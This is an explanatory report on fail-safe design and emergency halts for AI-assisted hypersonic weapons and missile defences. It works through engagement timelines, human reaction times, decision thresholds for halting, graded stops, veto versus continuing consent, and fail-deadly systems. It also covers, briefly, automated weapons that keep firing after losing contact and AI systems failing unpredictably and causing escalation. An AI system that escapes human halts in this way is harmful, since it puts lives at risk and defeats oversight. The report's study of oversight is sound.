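# Fail-Safe Designs and Emergency Off Switches for Military AI at Hypersonic Speed

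## What is being switched off, and what counts as fail-safe?

A hypersonic weapon is a missile that flies faster than five times the speed of sound (Mach 5, about 1.7 kilometres per second at sea level) and can manoeuvre on the way to its target. The American programmes in the Congressional Research Service's *Hypersonic Weapons* (2025) are mainly of two kinds. A hypersonic glide vehicle is launched by a rocket, then separates and glides to its target. A hypersonic cruise missile is powered in flight by an air-breathing engine. The United States has pursued such weapons since the early 2000s and is close to having one in service. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Army's Long-Range Hypersonic Weapon (LRHW)*, the Army and Navy test-launched their shared missile from Cape Canaveral on 26 March 2026, and that month an Army official expected the first operational rounds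 for the Army's version, Dark Eagle, "soon".

Hypersonic speed leaves both attacker and defender little time to correct a mistake. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, a glider can turn, which makes its target hard to predict and interceptors hard to direct at it. Armed forces respond by giving computers more of the work, so a person or a machine must be able to stop those computers when they are wrong. A *halt* is any act, by a person or a machine, that stops or suspends an engagement. An engagement is the whole sequence of events from detecting a target to hitting it.

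### Three systems under one name

Military AI at hypersonic speed can mean a hypersonic weapon that steers itself, a defence that fires at hypersonic weapons, or command software that recommends targets or assigns shots. Each may contain two sorts of software. Rule-based automation follows instructions and equations that engineers wrote. A learned component gets its behaviour from training, in which a program adjusts its internal numbers using examples or trial and error in simulation. Engineers can check a written rule by reading it, but they depend far more on testing to check a learned component. Governments keep most details of fielded systems secret, so much of the public evidence comes from research programmes.

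The relevant research on the self-steering weapon comes from Sandia National Laboratories, an American government laboratory that has made and tested hypersonic vehicles for more than thirty years. *The Big Bet*, Sandia's article on its ambitions, describes the best hypersonic vehicles of the time as flying fixed trajectories that planners had computed beforehand, which is the older kind of automation. In April 2019 Sandia announced what it hoped to add, qualifying all of it with the words "in theory". AI would draft a flight plan in minutes, compared with the weeks it took to plan a test launch, and a person would review and approve it. In flight, the vehicle would correct its own course within milliseconds if conditions changed or the target moved.

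The programme's slides describe the learned components. *Autonomy for Hypersonics* (McEntire, 2021) lists neural networks that recognise targets after training on synthetic data, and reinforcement learning (trial and error with a numerical reward) that steers a vehicle over areas where its sensors can best fix its position. *Efforts to Integrate Autonomous and AI Capabilities into Hypersonic Systems* (Roesler, 2020) sketches a scheme for training a simulated glider, which rewards getting closer to the target and penalises moving away and taking time. The scheme has no reward for breaking off an attack, so a glider trained that way would need an extra reward term or a halt from outside the learned component. Roesler also lists difficulties, including a lack of training data and a low tolerance for error.

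The plan was to move from simulation to a slow aircraft and then to a rocket experiment, and the first drones for it moved at about 5 mph, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Autonomy New Mexico interns build drones to test hypersonic tech*. The seven-year, $40 million campaign ended in 2024, with more than $40 million from other agencies to continue the work, according to Sandia's 2025 report *Catch me if you can?*. None of this establishes that any hypersonic weapon in service carries a learned component. The public evidence for learned target selection in combat comes from much slower machines. For example, investigators cited in Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* said the wreckage of a Russian drone that hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 held software that appeared to pick out its target by visual recognition.

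A defence against hypersonic weapons consists of sensors, fire-control software and interceptors. *Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) System*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, covers the software behind the American interceptors in Alaska. This software combines data from sensors around the world into one picture, supports planning and launch decisions, and relays targeting data to the interceptor in flight. Hand-written rules and equations of motion can do all of that, so it would be a guess to say that the software uses machine learning. Some research does use it. One project in McEntire's slides used reinforcement learning to train a team of slower vehicles to stop a hypersonic attacker, even after losing some of the vehicles or some of their communications. For interceptors built to stop hypersonic weapons, the Missile Defense Agency plans to demonstrate an interim one in 2027 and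 expects the Glide Phase Interceptor in the 2030s, according to DefenseScoop's *Missile Defense Agency looks to demo hypersonic weapon interceptor in 2027*.

Learned components are most established in command software. The Pentagon said in June 2026 that it would field AI tools for battle management, decision support and targeting, built as a network of AI agents, and an official insisted that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself. But the targeting doctrine approved that April, which reporters saw for Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, also describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating this software as a weapon system itself, since it can shape what gets hit before any missile is launched. That seems right for responsibility, but the distinction still matters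 for halting, because shutting down the software stops new recommendations and does nothing, by itself, to a missile already in the air.

The off switch in Sandia's 2019 plan has the same problem. A person monitoring the flight could regain control at any time by turning off the course-correcting function, but that would end the autonomy and leave the weapon flying.

### Degrees of autonomy

The usual vocabulary comes from a US Department of Defense policy directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* classifies weapon systems by who selects the target.

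- A *semi-autonomous* weapon engages only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A "fire and forget" homing missile qualifies if crews use it so that, as far as they can arrange, only the chosen target is in the seeker's view when the seeker switches on.
- An *autonomous* weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The Israeli Harpy drone, which could find and attack enemy radars from the early 1990s, arguably meets the definition, as Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out.
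- An *operator-supervised* weapon is an autonomous one that a person watches and can stop "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Anduril, an American defence company, has marketed its Altius drone this way.

The Altius also shows that whether a drone counts as autonomous or semi-autonomous can depend on its operators' orders as well as its hardware. It could act alone, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final call on each target, so it reportedly runs as a semi-autonomous drone.

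Autonomy is also distinct from AI. Harpy was on the market long before today's machine learning, and the International Committee of the Red Cross holds that a weapon using AI only to navigate is not necessarily autonomous. Roesler's roadmap for hypersonic vehicles shows where autonomy might begin. The early vehicles fly to coordinates that people set before launch. A later "position adapting" vehicle accepts new coordinates in flight, and a "target hunting" one starts with approximate coordinates and a target signature, then uses a sensor to identify the target at the end. Whether target hunting is semi-autonomous depends on how closely people have restricted it to one particular object. The last vehicle on the roadmap adapts its own flight plan and learns from the experience of other strike vehicles.

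The operator-supervised category contains a condition that is easy to miss. The person must be able to intervene in time. If an engagement is over before a competent operator can react, supervision exists on paper only, and the system behaves like any other autonomous weapon. (A White House memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update of the directive, so these definitions may shift.)

### Fail-safe does not always mean off

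A halt is meant to prevent an *unintended engagement*, which is the use of force against a person or object that the operators did not mean to attack. The directive's glossary does not define "fail-safe", a term from safety engineering. A *safe state* is the condition that designers choose for a system to enter when it fails or someone halts it, so that it does the least harm. A system is *fail-safe* if a failure puts it in that state without anyone acting. Train brakes are the standard example, because air pressure holds them off and a burst hose therefore stops the train. A *fail-operational* system keeps an essential function running after a failure. An airliner's flight controls must do this because the aircraft cannot stop in midair.

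Weapons fall between the train, which can fail safely by stopping, and the airliner, which has to keep flying. An interceptor battery that shuts down at the first fault will never shoot down a friendly aircraft, but it will also let an incoming missile through. In its definition of failure, the Department of Defense aims to cut unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission, not to minimise risk by never engaging. One reasonable design for a defence would therefore be fail-safe in its firing and fail-operational in its tracking, so that a fault removes permission to shoot but the crew can still see incoming targets. "Off" is barely a meaningful instruction for a vehicle already in flight, because cutting its guidance leaves a heavy object moving at more than a kilometre a second.

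### One engagement and its halt points

On 24 March 2025, off Hawaii, the US Navy and the Missile Defense Agency rehearsed most of the steps a destroyer would take to defend itself against a hypersonic glider. A C-17 aircraft launched a Sandia-built target towards the USS Pinckney. Data from space reached the ship through fire control, and the ship detected the target, tracked it and carried out a simulated engagement.

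The earliest halt point is activation, when commanders can set limits on the area a system covers, how long it stays active and the kinds of object it may attack. Under the directive, a weapon that cannot finish an engagement within the intended time and area must end it or get more input from an operator.

Then sensors *detect* an object, and software or a crew member *identifies* it from evidence such as its speed, height and course. A mistake in identification carries through every later step. Next, a person or a program *decides* to engage and assigns an interceptor. Up to this point, the available halt is to *hold fire*, which means the system keeps tracking but may not shoot. This is the mildest kind of halt because the crew can reverse it if the threat turns out to be real.

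After *launch*, that option is gone for the interceptor that has left. While it *flies*, only an *in-flight abort* can stop it, using onboard equipment to divert, disarm or destroy the missile before it hits. An interceptor that receives targeting updates has a channel to the ground, but its design determines whether that channel can carry an abort order and whether the missile can act on one. No halt points remain after the *hit*. In practice, the last chance to halt comes a little earlier, at the *last useful moment*, the latest time at which a halt command can still prevent the harm.

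The same stages are timed differently in a hypersonic strike. People identify the target and decide to attack it during planning, so they may have a long time to hold fire before launch, but the time after launch may be short. Sandia hopes to cut planning from weeks to minutes, which would shorten the period when a strike is easiest to stop. A vehicle that hunts for its target would go further by moving part of the identification to after launch, when only an in-flight abort could catch an error.

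### Why a red button is the wrong picture

An off switch depends on four steps, and pressing a button is only one of them. Something must sense that the engagement is going wrong, a person or program must decide to stop it, a signal must reach the weapon, and the weapon must act on the signal. If any step fails, the halt fails. For illustration, if each step works 95% of the time and the steps fail independently, the whole sequence works about 81% of the time (0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81). The delays also add up, and all four steps must finish before it is too late for a halt to help.

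The causes of failure listed by the Department of Defense affect all four links. Spoofing and decoys corrupt the sensing, a confusing display impairs the decision, jamming blocks the signal, and a malfunction or coding error can keep the weapon from carrying out the command. Assuming that failures are independent is also optimistic. If a faulty radar track makes the fire-control software mistake an airliner for a missile, the operator looking at the same track may make the same mistake and see no reason to press the button, even though it works.

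Some halts need fewer steps. A weapon with a time limit set before activation only has to check its own clock against that limit, and no radio message has to reach it. Such a limit is hard to jam and needs no one's attention in the moment. However, it can catch only errors that somebody anticipated, and a weapon can make a terrible mistake well within its permitted area and time.

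## How many seconds are there in which to stop an engagement?

An engagement can be stopped only if enough time remains after a mistake becomes apparent. Writers on hypersonic weapons often claim that there is almost none. Chierici (2025) writes in *Intent at Hypersonic Velocity* that human decision-makers have "virtually no window" to verify a threat, and Cowen and Williams (2021), in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, describe cycle times that "approach zero". Neither essay gives timings, but the curvature of the Earth, the speed of the missile and published studies of missile defence allow rough estimates. Armed forces keep the delays in their radars and fire-control software secret, so the worked examples here use assumed delays.

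### When a radar can first detect the missile

Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines, so a radar on a ship cannot detect a missile that is still below the horizon. If the radar is at height h₁ and the missile at height h₂, both in metres, the greatest distance in kilometres at which one has a clear line to the other is about

d = 4.12 (√h₁ + √h₂)

This is Pythagoras' theorem applied to a sphere. A line of sight from height h touches the surface at a distance of about √(2Rh), where R is the Earth's radius. The atmosphere bends radar waves slightly downwards, so engineers use four thirds of the true radius, or about 8,500 km. The distance is then 4.12√h km, with h in metres. Adding the distances for the radar's height and the missile's height gives the maximum range at which the radar has a line of sight to the missile.

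Suppose a ship's radar is 20 m above the sea and a missile approaches at a height of 10 m. The formula gives 4.12 × (4.47 + 3.16), or about 31 km. At Mach 5 the missile covers that distance in about 18 seconds. This is a limiting case, because drag and heating in the dense air near sea level make sustained flight at Mach 5 extremely hard, and hypersonic weapons spend most of their flight much higher.

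A glider flying at Mach 8 and an altitude of 30 km comes over the same ship's horizon about 730 km away. Sound travels at only about 300 metres per second in the cold air at that height, so Mach 8 is about 2.4 km/s and the glider takes about five minutes to arrive. The crew has about 16 times as long to respond as with the low missile, even though the glider flies about 40% faster.

| Radar and missile | Line of sight | Missile speed | Time until arrival |
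|---|---|---|---|
| Mast at 20 m, missile at 10 m, Mach 0.9 | 31 km | 0.3 km/s | about 100 s |
| Mast at 20 m, missile at 10 m, Mach 5 | 31 km | 1.7 km/s | about 18 s |
| Aircraft at 9,000 m above the ship, missile at 10 m, Mach 5 | 404 km | 1.7 km/s | about 4 min |
| Mast at 20 m, glider at 30 km, Mach 8 | 732 km | 2.4 km/s | about 5 min |

Geometry therefore matters at least as much as speed. Doubling the mast's height gives the crew less than five more seconds against the low missile, but putting a radar on an aircraft gives them more than three and a half extra minutes. These are upper limits, since a radar also needs enough power to detect a small object at that range and several echoes before the software can form a track.

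### Counting back from the harm

The last useful moment depends on the delays in the halt itself:

last useful moment = time of irreversible harm − (noticing + deciding + signalling + acting)

The formula counts only the delays still to come. If the operator has already noticed the mistake and decided to stop, the first two delays are zero, and the formula gives the latest time to send the command. If the operator hasn't noticed anything yet, it gives the latest time at which evidence of the mistake can appear and still be useful. The moment of irreversible harm may come slightly before the hit, because fragments of an interceptor that blows up near an aircraft can still strike it.

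If the ship fires at the low missile in the earlier example five seconds after detecting it, the missile has already flown 8.5 km and is about 23 km away. If the interceptor averages 1 km/s, the two approach each other at 2.7 km/s and meet about 8.5 seconds after launch. The crew therefore has five seconds to hold fire and then about 8.5 seconds to abort the interceptor in flight.

The four delays use up much of that time. Suppose a person takes one second to notice that something is wrong and three to decide, and the signal and the interceptor's response take half a second each. Evidence of the problem must then appear within 3.5 seconds of launch. An automatic monitor that notices and decides in a tenth of a second could use evidence that arrives as late as 7.4 seconds after launch. A radio wave crosses 30 km in a ten-thousandth of a second, so its travel time adds almost nothing. A relay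 through a satellite in geostationary orbit adds about a quarter of a second, and encoding and checking the command adds further delay.

The crew would have longer to decide about the glider, but not the full five minutes. The same interceptor would need about 100 seconds to meet the glider 100 km from the ship, so it would have to launch about 160 seconds after the first detection. The crew would have those 160 seconds to hold fire and then up to 100 seconds to abort.

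Mistaken engagements can also last longer than correct ones. If a fault in the tracking software gave an airliner flying at 250 metres per second the speed of a missile, an interceptor launched after the same five seconds would need about 24 seconds to reach it instead of 8.5. The crew would not know they had the extra time, because their display would show the false speed. Chierici points out that airliners and Mach 5 weapons produce such different data that software may rarely confuse them. That is plausible as long as the speed measurement is sound, but the difference gives no protection when the track is false or the object is a friendly missile.

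### How quickly people react, cancel and judge

Psychologists measure *simple reaction time* by having someone watch a screen and press a key as soon as a light or shape appears. Healthy young adults usually take 0.2 to 0.25 seconds. They know what will appear and what to do, so this is close to the minimum for any human response to something on a display.

Cancelling an action takes about as long. In the *stop-signal task*, participants press a key whenever an arrow appears, unless a tone follows the arrow, as it does in a minority of trials. A successful stop produces no key press to time, so researchers infer how long stopping takes. They vary the delay before the tone until the participant manages to stop about half the time, which means that pressing and stopping are taking until about the same moment to finish. If key presses normally take 0.45 seconds and the tone comes 0.23 seconds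 after the arrow, stopping must take about 0.22 seconds. This *stop-signal reaction time* is usually between 0.2 and 0.25 seconds in healthy young adults.

An officer already reaching for a launch key could therefore pull back if a clear warning came about a quarter of a second before contact. The measurement covers only how quickly the officer can cancel their own movement. Once the missile has launched, the officer has to start a new action, and the signal and the interceptor add further delay.

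In both tasks the participant can respond to the signal without interpreting it. People react more slowly when they have to interpret what they see. In driving studies, people take about 0.7 seconds to reach the brake pedal when they expect to brake, and about 1.5 seconds when an obstacle surprises them. The designers of the collision-avoidance system on airliners allow trained pilots five seconds to begin the first manoeuvre, even though the instruction is simply to climb or descend.

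Judging an ambiguous radar track takes much longer. The crew may compare it with known flights, query its transponder (the device that identifies an aircraft to radar) or call it by radio and wait for an answer, and a display that already labels the track hostile may bias their conclusion. There is no standard laboratory value for this kind of judgement because the time depends on which checks are available. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) calculates the effect of allowing 30 seconds of "decision time" for defenders to check whether a reported launch is an intercontinental missile, another type of missile or a spoof, and whether their own system is working properly. The 30 seconds are a planning assumption and were not derived by timing crews, but they exceed the low missile's entire 18-second flight.

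### Boost-phase interception from space

Interceptors in orbit would put the most pressure on human judgement, because every second spent deciding reduces the distance they can cover. They would target intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which fly far faster than Mach 5 but follow a predictable arc once their engines stop. *The Golden Dome Proposal* (Lamb, 2026) divides an ICBM's flight into a boost phase of about three minutes while the engines burn, a midcourse phase of 20 to 30 minutes in space, and a terminal phase of about 30 seconds as the warhead falls through the atmosphere. A hit during the boost phase can stop the missile before it releases its warheads. An American executive order of January 2025 calls for space-based interceptors that can do this, as part of the missile defence programme now called Golden Dome. Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026) consider them a poor choice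 in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, because they would be expensive and easy to circumvent.

In the American Physical Society's model, satellites would detect the Hwasong-18, a solid-fuelled North Korean ICBM, about 30 seconds after launch, and 15 seconds later the defence would know its path well enough to fire. The interceptor would have to hit it by about 165 seconds after launch, or 10 to 20 seconds earlier to protect northern American cities and Alaska, so it would have at most 120 seconds to fly. Satellites would detect the slower-burning, liquid-fuelled Hwasong-15 at 45 seconds, and the defence could fire at 65. The interceptor would have to hit by 285 seconds, which leaves 220 seconds of flight.

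Other studies reach similar figures. Williams and Dahlgren (2022), in *Boost-Phase Missile Defense*, collected two decades of estimates and found engagement windows of 125 to 151 seconds for solid-fuelled ICBMs and 175 to 235 seconds for liquid-fuelled ones. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome* gives interceptors about 100 to 200 seconds to reach the missile. According to Physics Today's *APS Study Points to Severe Limits on Boost-Phase Missile Defense*, the Society's earlier study concluded that the defence would have time for only one shot. The figures agree partly because the studies share assumptions. Several of those collected by Williams and Dahlgren use the same 30 or 45 seconds for detection, because thick cloud could hide the missile from infrared satellites until it had climbed to 7 km.

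All the Society's timings above assume that the system fires almost automatically. The Society also calculated how many interceptors would have to be in orbit to always keep enough within reach if people had 30 seconds to decide.

| Attack | Interceptors with no decision time | Interceptors with 30 seconds to decide |
|---|---|---|
| One Hwasong-15 (liquid fuel) | 400 | 500 |
| Ten Hwasong-15s | 4,000 | 5,500 |
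| One Hwasong-18 (solid fuel) | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| Ten Hwasong-18s | 16,000 | 36,000 |

A rough calculation shows why losing 30 seconds matters more against the solid-fuelled missile. The Society's model interceptor accelerates at an average of 10 g to 4 km/s. That takes about 40 seconds, during which it covers half the distance it would cover at full speed. It can therefore travel about 4 × (120 − 20) = 400 km in 120 seconds, but only about 280 km in 90 seconds. The area it can reach is proportional to the square of that distance, so the defence needs about (400/280)² ≈ 2 times as many interceptors. The Society's more detailed method gives 2.25 times. Against the liquid-fuelled missile, 30 seconds is a smaller share of the flight, and the defence needs only a quarter more interceptors.

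The Society estimates that the first 400 interceptors would cost $8 billion to $13 billion. At the same cost each, the extra 2,000 needed to give people 30 seconds to decide about a single Hwasong-18 would cost $40 billion to $65 billion. Cheap commercial launches might cut such costs by a factor of ten or more, if the hardware proved reliable enough. For interceptors on drones, 30 seconds of decision time would shrink the area from which they could reach a Hwasong-18 so much that no safe position would remain if the missile were launched from the Society's chosen site.

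Better sensors could provide some of the missing time. Williams and Dahlgren report that airborne radar might detect a launch 10 to 15 seconds sooner than satellites, and the American Physical Society says machine learning might speed up tracking by an amount nobody has yet quantified. Commanders could use those seconds to check the target or to let interceptors reach farther, but an attacker can remove some of them by shortening the missile's boost. *The "Golden Dome"*, a 2026 conference abstract, notes that a missile from the nearest Russian base could hit Seattle after boosting for 150 seconds instead of the usual 170 or so.

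Another option is to fire first and keep checking while the interceptor flies. A space-based interceptor launched 45 seconds after the ICBM might have up to two minutes before impact, ample time for a 30-second check. These interceptors need a data link for steering, but the link may not be able to carry an abort order. Even if the interceptor were aborted, a false alarm would use it up. The launch could also be provocative, because the same weapons could destroy satellites and another country might mistake it for an attack on its own satellites.

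### Does everything happen in milliseconds?

Some steps in an engagement happen too fast for a person to approve each one. At Mach 5 a missile moves 1.7 metres in a millisecond, and the course corrections that Sandia hopes to automate would take milliseconds. The American Physical Society's model interceptor has to respond to steering commands in less than a tenth of a second as it closes on its target. Chierici writes that AI could orchestrate a response "in fractions of a second", but this describes how fast a computer might produce an answer, not how soon the defenders need one.

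The decision to engage takes place over seconds or minutes. The time from first detection to interception is about 13 seconds for the low missile and more than four minutes for the glider. The claim about milliseconds is therefore wrong by a factor of thousands when applied to whole engagements.

Thirteen seconds is long enough for an alert operator to obey a clear order to stop, but far too short to investigate a doubtful track. Against a low, fast missile, people have to make most of their judgements before anything appears on the radar, by limiting where and when the system may fire, and leave the rest to an automatic monitor. Against a glider, they have time for some checks if the software shows them the track early. If it alerts them only when it is ready to fire, they may have as little time as they would against the low missile.

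## What should the system do when it is told to stop?

The right response to a stop command depends on what the system was protecting as well as what it was about to hit. If a test rocket veers off course over an empty range, a safety officer can destroy it and lose only the rocket and some data. Shutting down a missile defence battery during an attack is more dangerous because it also lets real missiles through.

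Factory machines rarely pose this problem. The international standard for emergency stops, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), requires them to be designed so that people can press the button without having to consider the effects. The standard does not cover machines where an emergency stop would not reduce the risk, and a missile defence under attack may be one of them. If so, somebody has to weigh the effects of stopping it, mostly in advance.

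### How sure must the crew be?

Suppose a defence system is about to fire at an object and someone doubts that it is hostile. Let p be the probability that the object is not hostile, E the harm of hitting it in that case, and M the harm a hostile object would do if the system let it through. Assume for now that interceptors always hit.

- If the crew fires, harm follows only if the object is not hostile, so the expected harm is pE.
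- If the crew halts, harm follows only if the object is hostile, so the expected harm is (1 − p)M.

Halting is better when pE > (1 − p)M. Adding pM to both sides gives p(M + E) > M, so the crew should halt if

p > M/(M + E)

M is 300 for a ship whose 300 people would all die if a real missile got through. If the object might be a friendly jet with a crew of two, E is 2 and the threshold is 300/302, or about 0.993. If it might be an airliner with 300 people aboard, E is also 300 and the threshold is 0.5, so the ship's crew should halt as soon as the object is more likely to be harmless than hostile.

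In the jet example, this rule has the uncomfortable result that the ship should fire at an object that is 99% likely to be on its own side, because on average firing would kill 1.98 people and halting would kill three.

The threshold also shows how strong the evidence has to be. Suppose that in wartime only one in 50 objects approaching the ship in this way is friendly, so the odds that an object is friendly start at 1 to 49. The jet's threshold is odds of 150 to 1. For a piece of evidence such as a coded radio reply to raise the odds that far, it would have to be 150 × 49 = 7,350 times as likely to come from a friendly jet as from an attacker. If one in 50 were an airliner instead, evidence 49 times as likely to come from an airliner as from an attacker would be enough.

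### What the threshold leaves out

Interceptors can miss. If they are equally likely to hit an airliner or a missile, the chance of a hit cancels out and the threshold stays the same. But an airliner is much easier to hit than a manoeuvring missile. If the interceptor would hit the airliner 90% of the time and the missile only 50% of the time, the threshold falls from 0.5 to about 0.36, because firing protects the ship less than the simple formula assumes.

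The crew may also be able to wait. If they could check for a few more seconds and still stop a real attacker four times out of five, the expected loss from a hostile object would be 60 lives instead of 300. They should then hold fire if the chance that the object is an airliner is at least 17% (60/360). For the jet, the threshold falls only to about 97%. Based on the earlier timings, a crew would often have time to wait against the glider but rarely against the low missile.

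A more basic difficulty is that nobody knows p very well. Software can display a confidence of 99.3%, but engineers can verify that figure only by checking many such predictions against what the objects turned out to be. Few attacks have occurred, so they have little data. A corrupted track could also make the figure badly wrong, and it would look just as precise.

Counting lives in a single engagement also omits some consequences. Shooting down a neutral country's airliner could bring that country into the war, which raises E. A sunken ship can no longer protect the rest of the fleet, which raises M. And the formula treats killing people with one's own missile as no worse than failing to save the same number, which many people would reject.

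The formula is therefore more useful for comparing designs and standing orders than for calculating an answer during an attack. American air-defence crews already use standing orders that set a rough threshold in words. Under *weapons free* they may fire at anything they have not identified as friendly. Under *weapons tight* they may fire only at objects they have identified as hostile, and under *weapons hold* only in self-defence or on a direct order.

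### Halting part of a defence

A stop command does not have to stop everything. A graded halt removes only some of the system's permissions or functions.

| Halt | What stops | What continues | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | New launches | Detection, tracking and the guidance of interceptors in flight | Real attackers get closer |
| One sector or target class | Launches in one direction or at one kind of object | Defence against everything else | An attacker may come from that sector or imitate that class |
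| Self-defence only | Launches at objects heading elsewhere | Protection of the unit itself | Neighbouring ships or towns lose cover |
| Return to manual | Automatic launches | Launches that a person orders | People may be too slow |
| Full power-off | Everything | Nothing | The crew loses its radar picture, and restarting takes time |

A broad halt raises M because it also removes protection against known attackers. Suppose the possible airliner appears at the same time as four missiles that are certainly hostile, each heading for a different ship with 300 people aboard. Holding fire only on the doubtful track is right once p exceeds 0.5. Cutting the power would also expose 1,200 people to the four missiles, while firing at the airliner could kill at most 300. A power-off would therefore be wrong even if the crew were certain that the object was an airliner.

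Full power-off makes sense when M is close to zero, as in a peacetime exercise, or when the system keeps launching after an order to hold fire. Closing a sector to automatic fire suits a known air route. If airliners use a corridor that covers 30 of the 360 degrees around a ship, and attackers are equally likely to come from any direction, closing that sector gives up a twelfth of the automatic coverage. But an enemy who knows about the corridor will not choose directions at random.

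Returning to manual can hand a person a problem that is already out of control. Cowen and Williams call automation "brittle" if it compensates for a growing fault until it suddenly fails. Their example is an uncrewed boat that raises its engine power to stay in position while seaweed fouls its propeller. They recommend *graceful degradation*, in which the automation warns the operator that it is compensating and gives up functions gradually. A missile defence could, for example, show that two of its sensors disagree before the gap between them is large enough to halt the system. Against the low missile, a return to manual without such a warning would probably have the same effect as holding fire.

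### Stop categories for machines

Engineers have long distinguished between stopping a machine and cutting its power. The electrical standard IEC 60204-1 defines three stop categories, which the robot maker ABB reproduces in its *Safety manual for robot*.

- *Category 0* cuts the power to the motors at once.
- *Category 1* uses the power to bring the machine to a controlled stop and then cuts it.
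- *Category 2* brings the machine to a controlled stop and leaves the power on.

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (1996), the first edition of the emergency-stop standard, required an emergency stop to be category 0 or 1. *Stop Category*, a glossary by the sensor manufacturer wenglor, also rules out category 2 when there is danger. The likely reason is that a motor that still has power can restart if its controls are faulty.

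Holding fire is closest to a category 2 stop, which the machinery rules do not allow for emergencies. The design suggested earlier avoids this conflict because its firing is fail-safe and its tracking is fail-operational. A category 0 stop on the firing circuit alone would cut the current that ignites the rocket motors, so a software fault could not launch anything. If interceptors already in flight depend on the ship for guidance, they would need something like a category 1 stop, because the ship would have to abort them before it stopped guiding them.

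The machinery standard allows such a split. Under ISO's 2015 edition, each emergency stop controls a defined section of the machinery and must leave other protective functions, such as fire suppression, working. It may also have to keep some equipment running, such as a magnetic chuck, which holds a metal part in place magnetically and could release it if it lost power.

The same standard requires that resetting the stop does not restart the machine. This rule matters at least as much for a weapon. While a defence holds fire, its software may keep calculating launch times for every object it tracks. If lifting the hold released all those shots at once, some would be based on outdated data, so each shot should require a new check.

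### A veto or continuing consent

A *veto* lets the system act unless someone stops it, whereas *continuing consent* lets it act only while someone keeps renewing its permission. The two can look the same to a crew on a quiet day. But if the link to the system fails, a weapon subject to a veto goes on firing and nobody can stop it, while one that needs continuing consent stops firing and can't be told to resume.

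The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires continuing consent for some civilian machines. A remote-controlled machine must stop automatically if it receives no validation signal within a set time. A self-propelled machine steered by someone on foot may move only while that person keeps operating the control. The regulation excludes machinery specially designed for military purposes, so it does not bind weapon makers.

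The threshold derived above also helps to choose between a veto and continuing consent for a weapon. If the link fails under a veto, the weapon may hit something harmless, with an expected loss of pE. If it fails under continuing consent, a real attacker may get through, with an expected loss of (1 − p)M. Continuing consent is therefore safer when p exceeds M/(M + E). Here p is the proportion of harmless objects among everything the system would fire at on its own. It is probably high for a ship near a busy airport in peacetime and low for a fleet already under missile attack, so a single permanent setting would be wrong for one of them. Commanders have to choose the setting before the link fails, and an enemy who learns it may try to exploit it by jamming the link.

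The time between renewals matters too. In the 13-second engagement with the low missile, a permission that lasts ten seconds would restrain the weapon very little. A one-second permission would restrain it much more, but if one renewal in a thousand were lost at random, the defence would shut down about every 17 minutes. If it shut down only after three lost renewals in a row, random shutdowns would occur about once in 30 years, and a halt would take only two seconds longer. Jamming would still shut the defence down, because it would block all three renewals.

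Cowen and Williams prefer "management by consent" to "management by exception", in which a person reacts only when something looks wrong. They argue that people who watch a reliable system for a long time stop questioning it. They do not extend their preference for consent to cases where there is almost no time to respond, which are also the hardest to supervise. Their essay proposes experiments but reports no results, so it does not establish that consent keeps operators attentive. Someone who has to renew permission every second may do so out of habit. A pause that makes the operator look at a particular track would probably help more than a button they hold down all day.

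### Systems that attack when nobody answers

A *fail-deadly* system is designed so that a loss of contact or control leads to an attack. The best-known example is Perimeter, a nuclear command system that the Soviet Union put into service in the mid-1980s. Most public knowledge of it comes from former Soviet officers. By their accounts, the high command would activate Perimeter in a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and it lost contact with the leadership, a small crew in a deep bunker could launch rockets that would fly over the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving nuclear missiles. Soviet planners reportedly considered and rejected a version without the crew.

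Perimeter was meant to deter an attack. An enemy would gain less from killing the Soviet leadership if it knew that retaliation would follow anyway. The system may also have calmed Soviet leaders, since those who trusted it had less reason to launch their missiles on an uncertain warning.

Under this design, the crew in the bunker would have a good reason not to launch, even though the threat depends on their willingness to do so. Once the enemy's missiles have landed, retaliation saves nobody, so M is zero and the threshold formula favours halting however small the chance of a false alarm. A planner who cared only about making the threat credible would want to remove the crew, but then nobody could stop a launch if faulty sensors and a broken link caused a false alarm.

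Military enthusiasts for AI have been wary of automating this decision. *Assessing the Dangers* (Klare, 2023) quotes Jack Shanahan, who headed the Pentagon's AI centre in 2019, calling nuclear command and control the "one area where I pause". A conventional defence that keeps firing after it loses contact is far less dangerous, because its interceptors are limited in range and number, and a time limit can end its permission to fire before they run out.

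### When neither force wants to halt first

If two opposing forces both use automated weapons, a mistake by one can set off a response by the other that looks like a deliberate attack. Klare reports analysts' fears that AI-enabled systems could fail unpredictably and cause uncontrolled escalation. He also describes a danger specific to hypersonic weapons. A country that used them early in a conventional war to destroy radars and command posts might appear to be preparing a nuclear first strike.

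Both forces might be safer if they halted together, but the one that halts first becomes vulnerable. Let C be the expected loss from accidental fighting if a force leaves its system running. Let V be the loss if it halts and the opponent attacks during the pause, and r the probability that the opponent does so. Halting is better when rV < C, or

r < C/V

Suppose that leaving the system on carries a 1% chance of an accidental war that would kill 10,000 of the force's own people, so C is 100. If an attack during the pause would kill 2,000, the force should halt only if r is below 5%, meaning it is more than 95% sure that the opponent will not take advantage. The opponent may reason the same way, and then both leave their systems on, although each would prefer that both were off. Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*. Reassurance can solve it, but will not be enough if one side would rather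 attack a halted opponent than halt as well.

Graded halts can help by reducing V. If each side stops its automated strikes but keeps defending itself, an attack during the pause might kill 200 people instead of 2,000. Each side could then accept up to a 50% chance that the other would attack.

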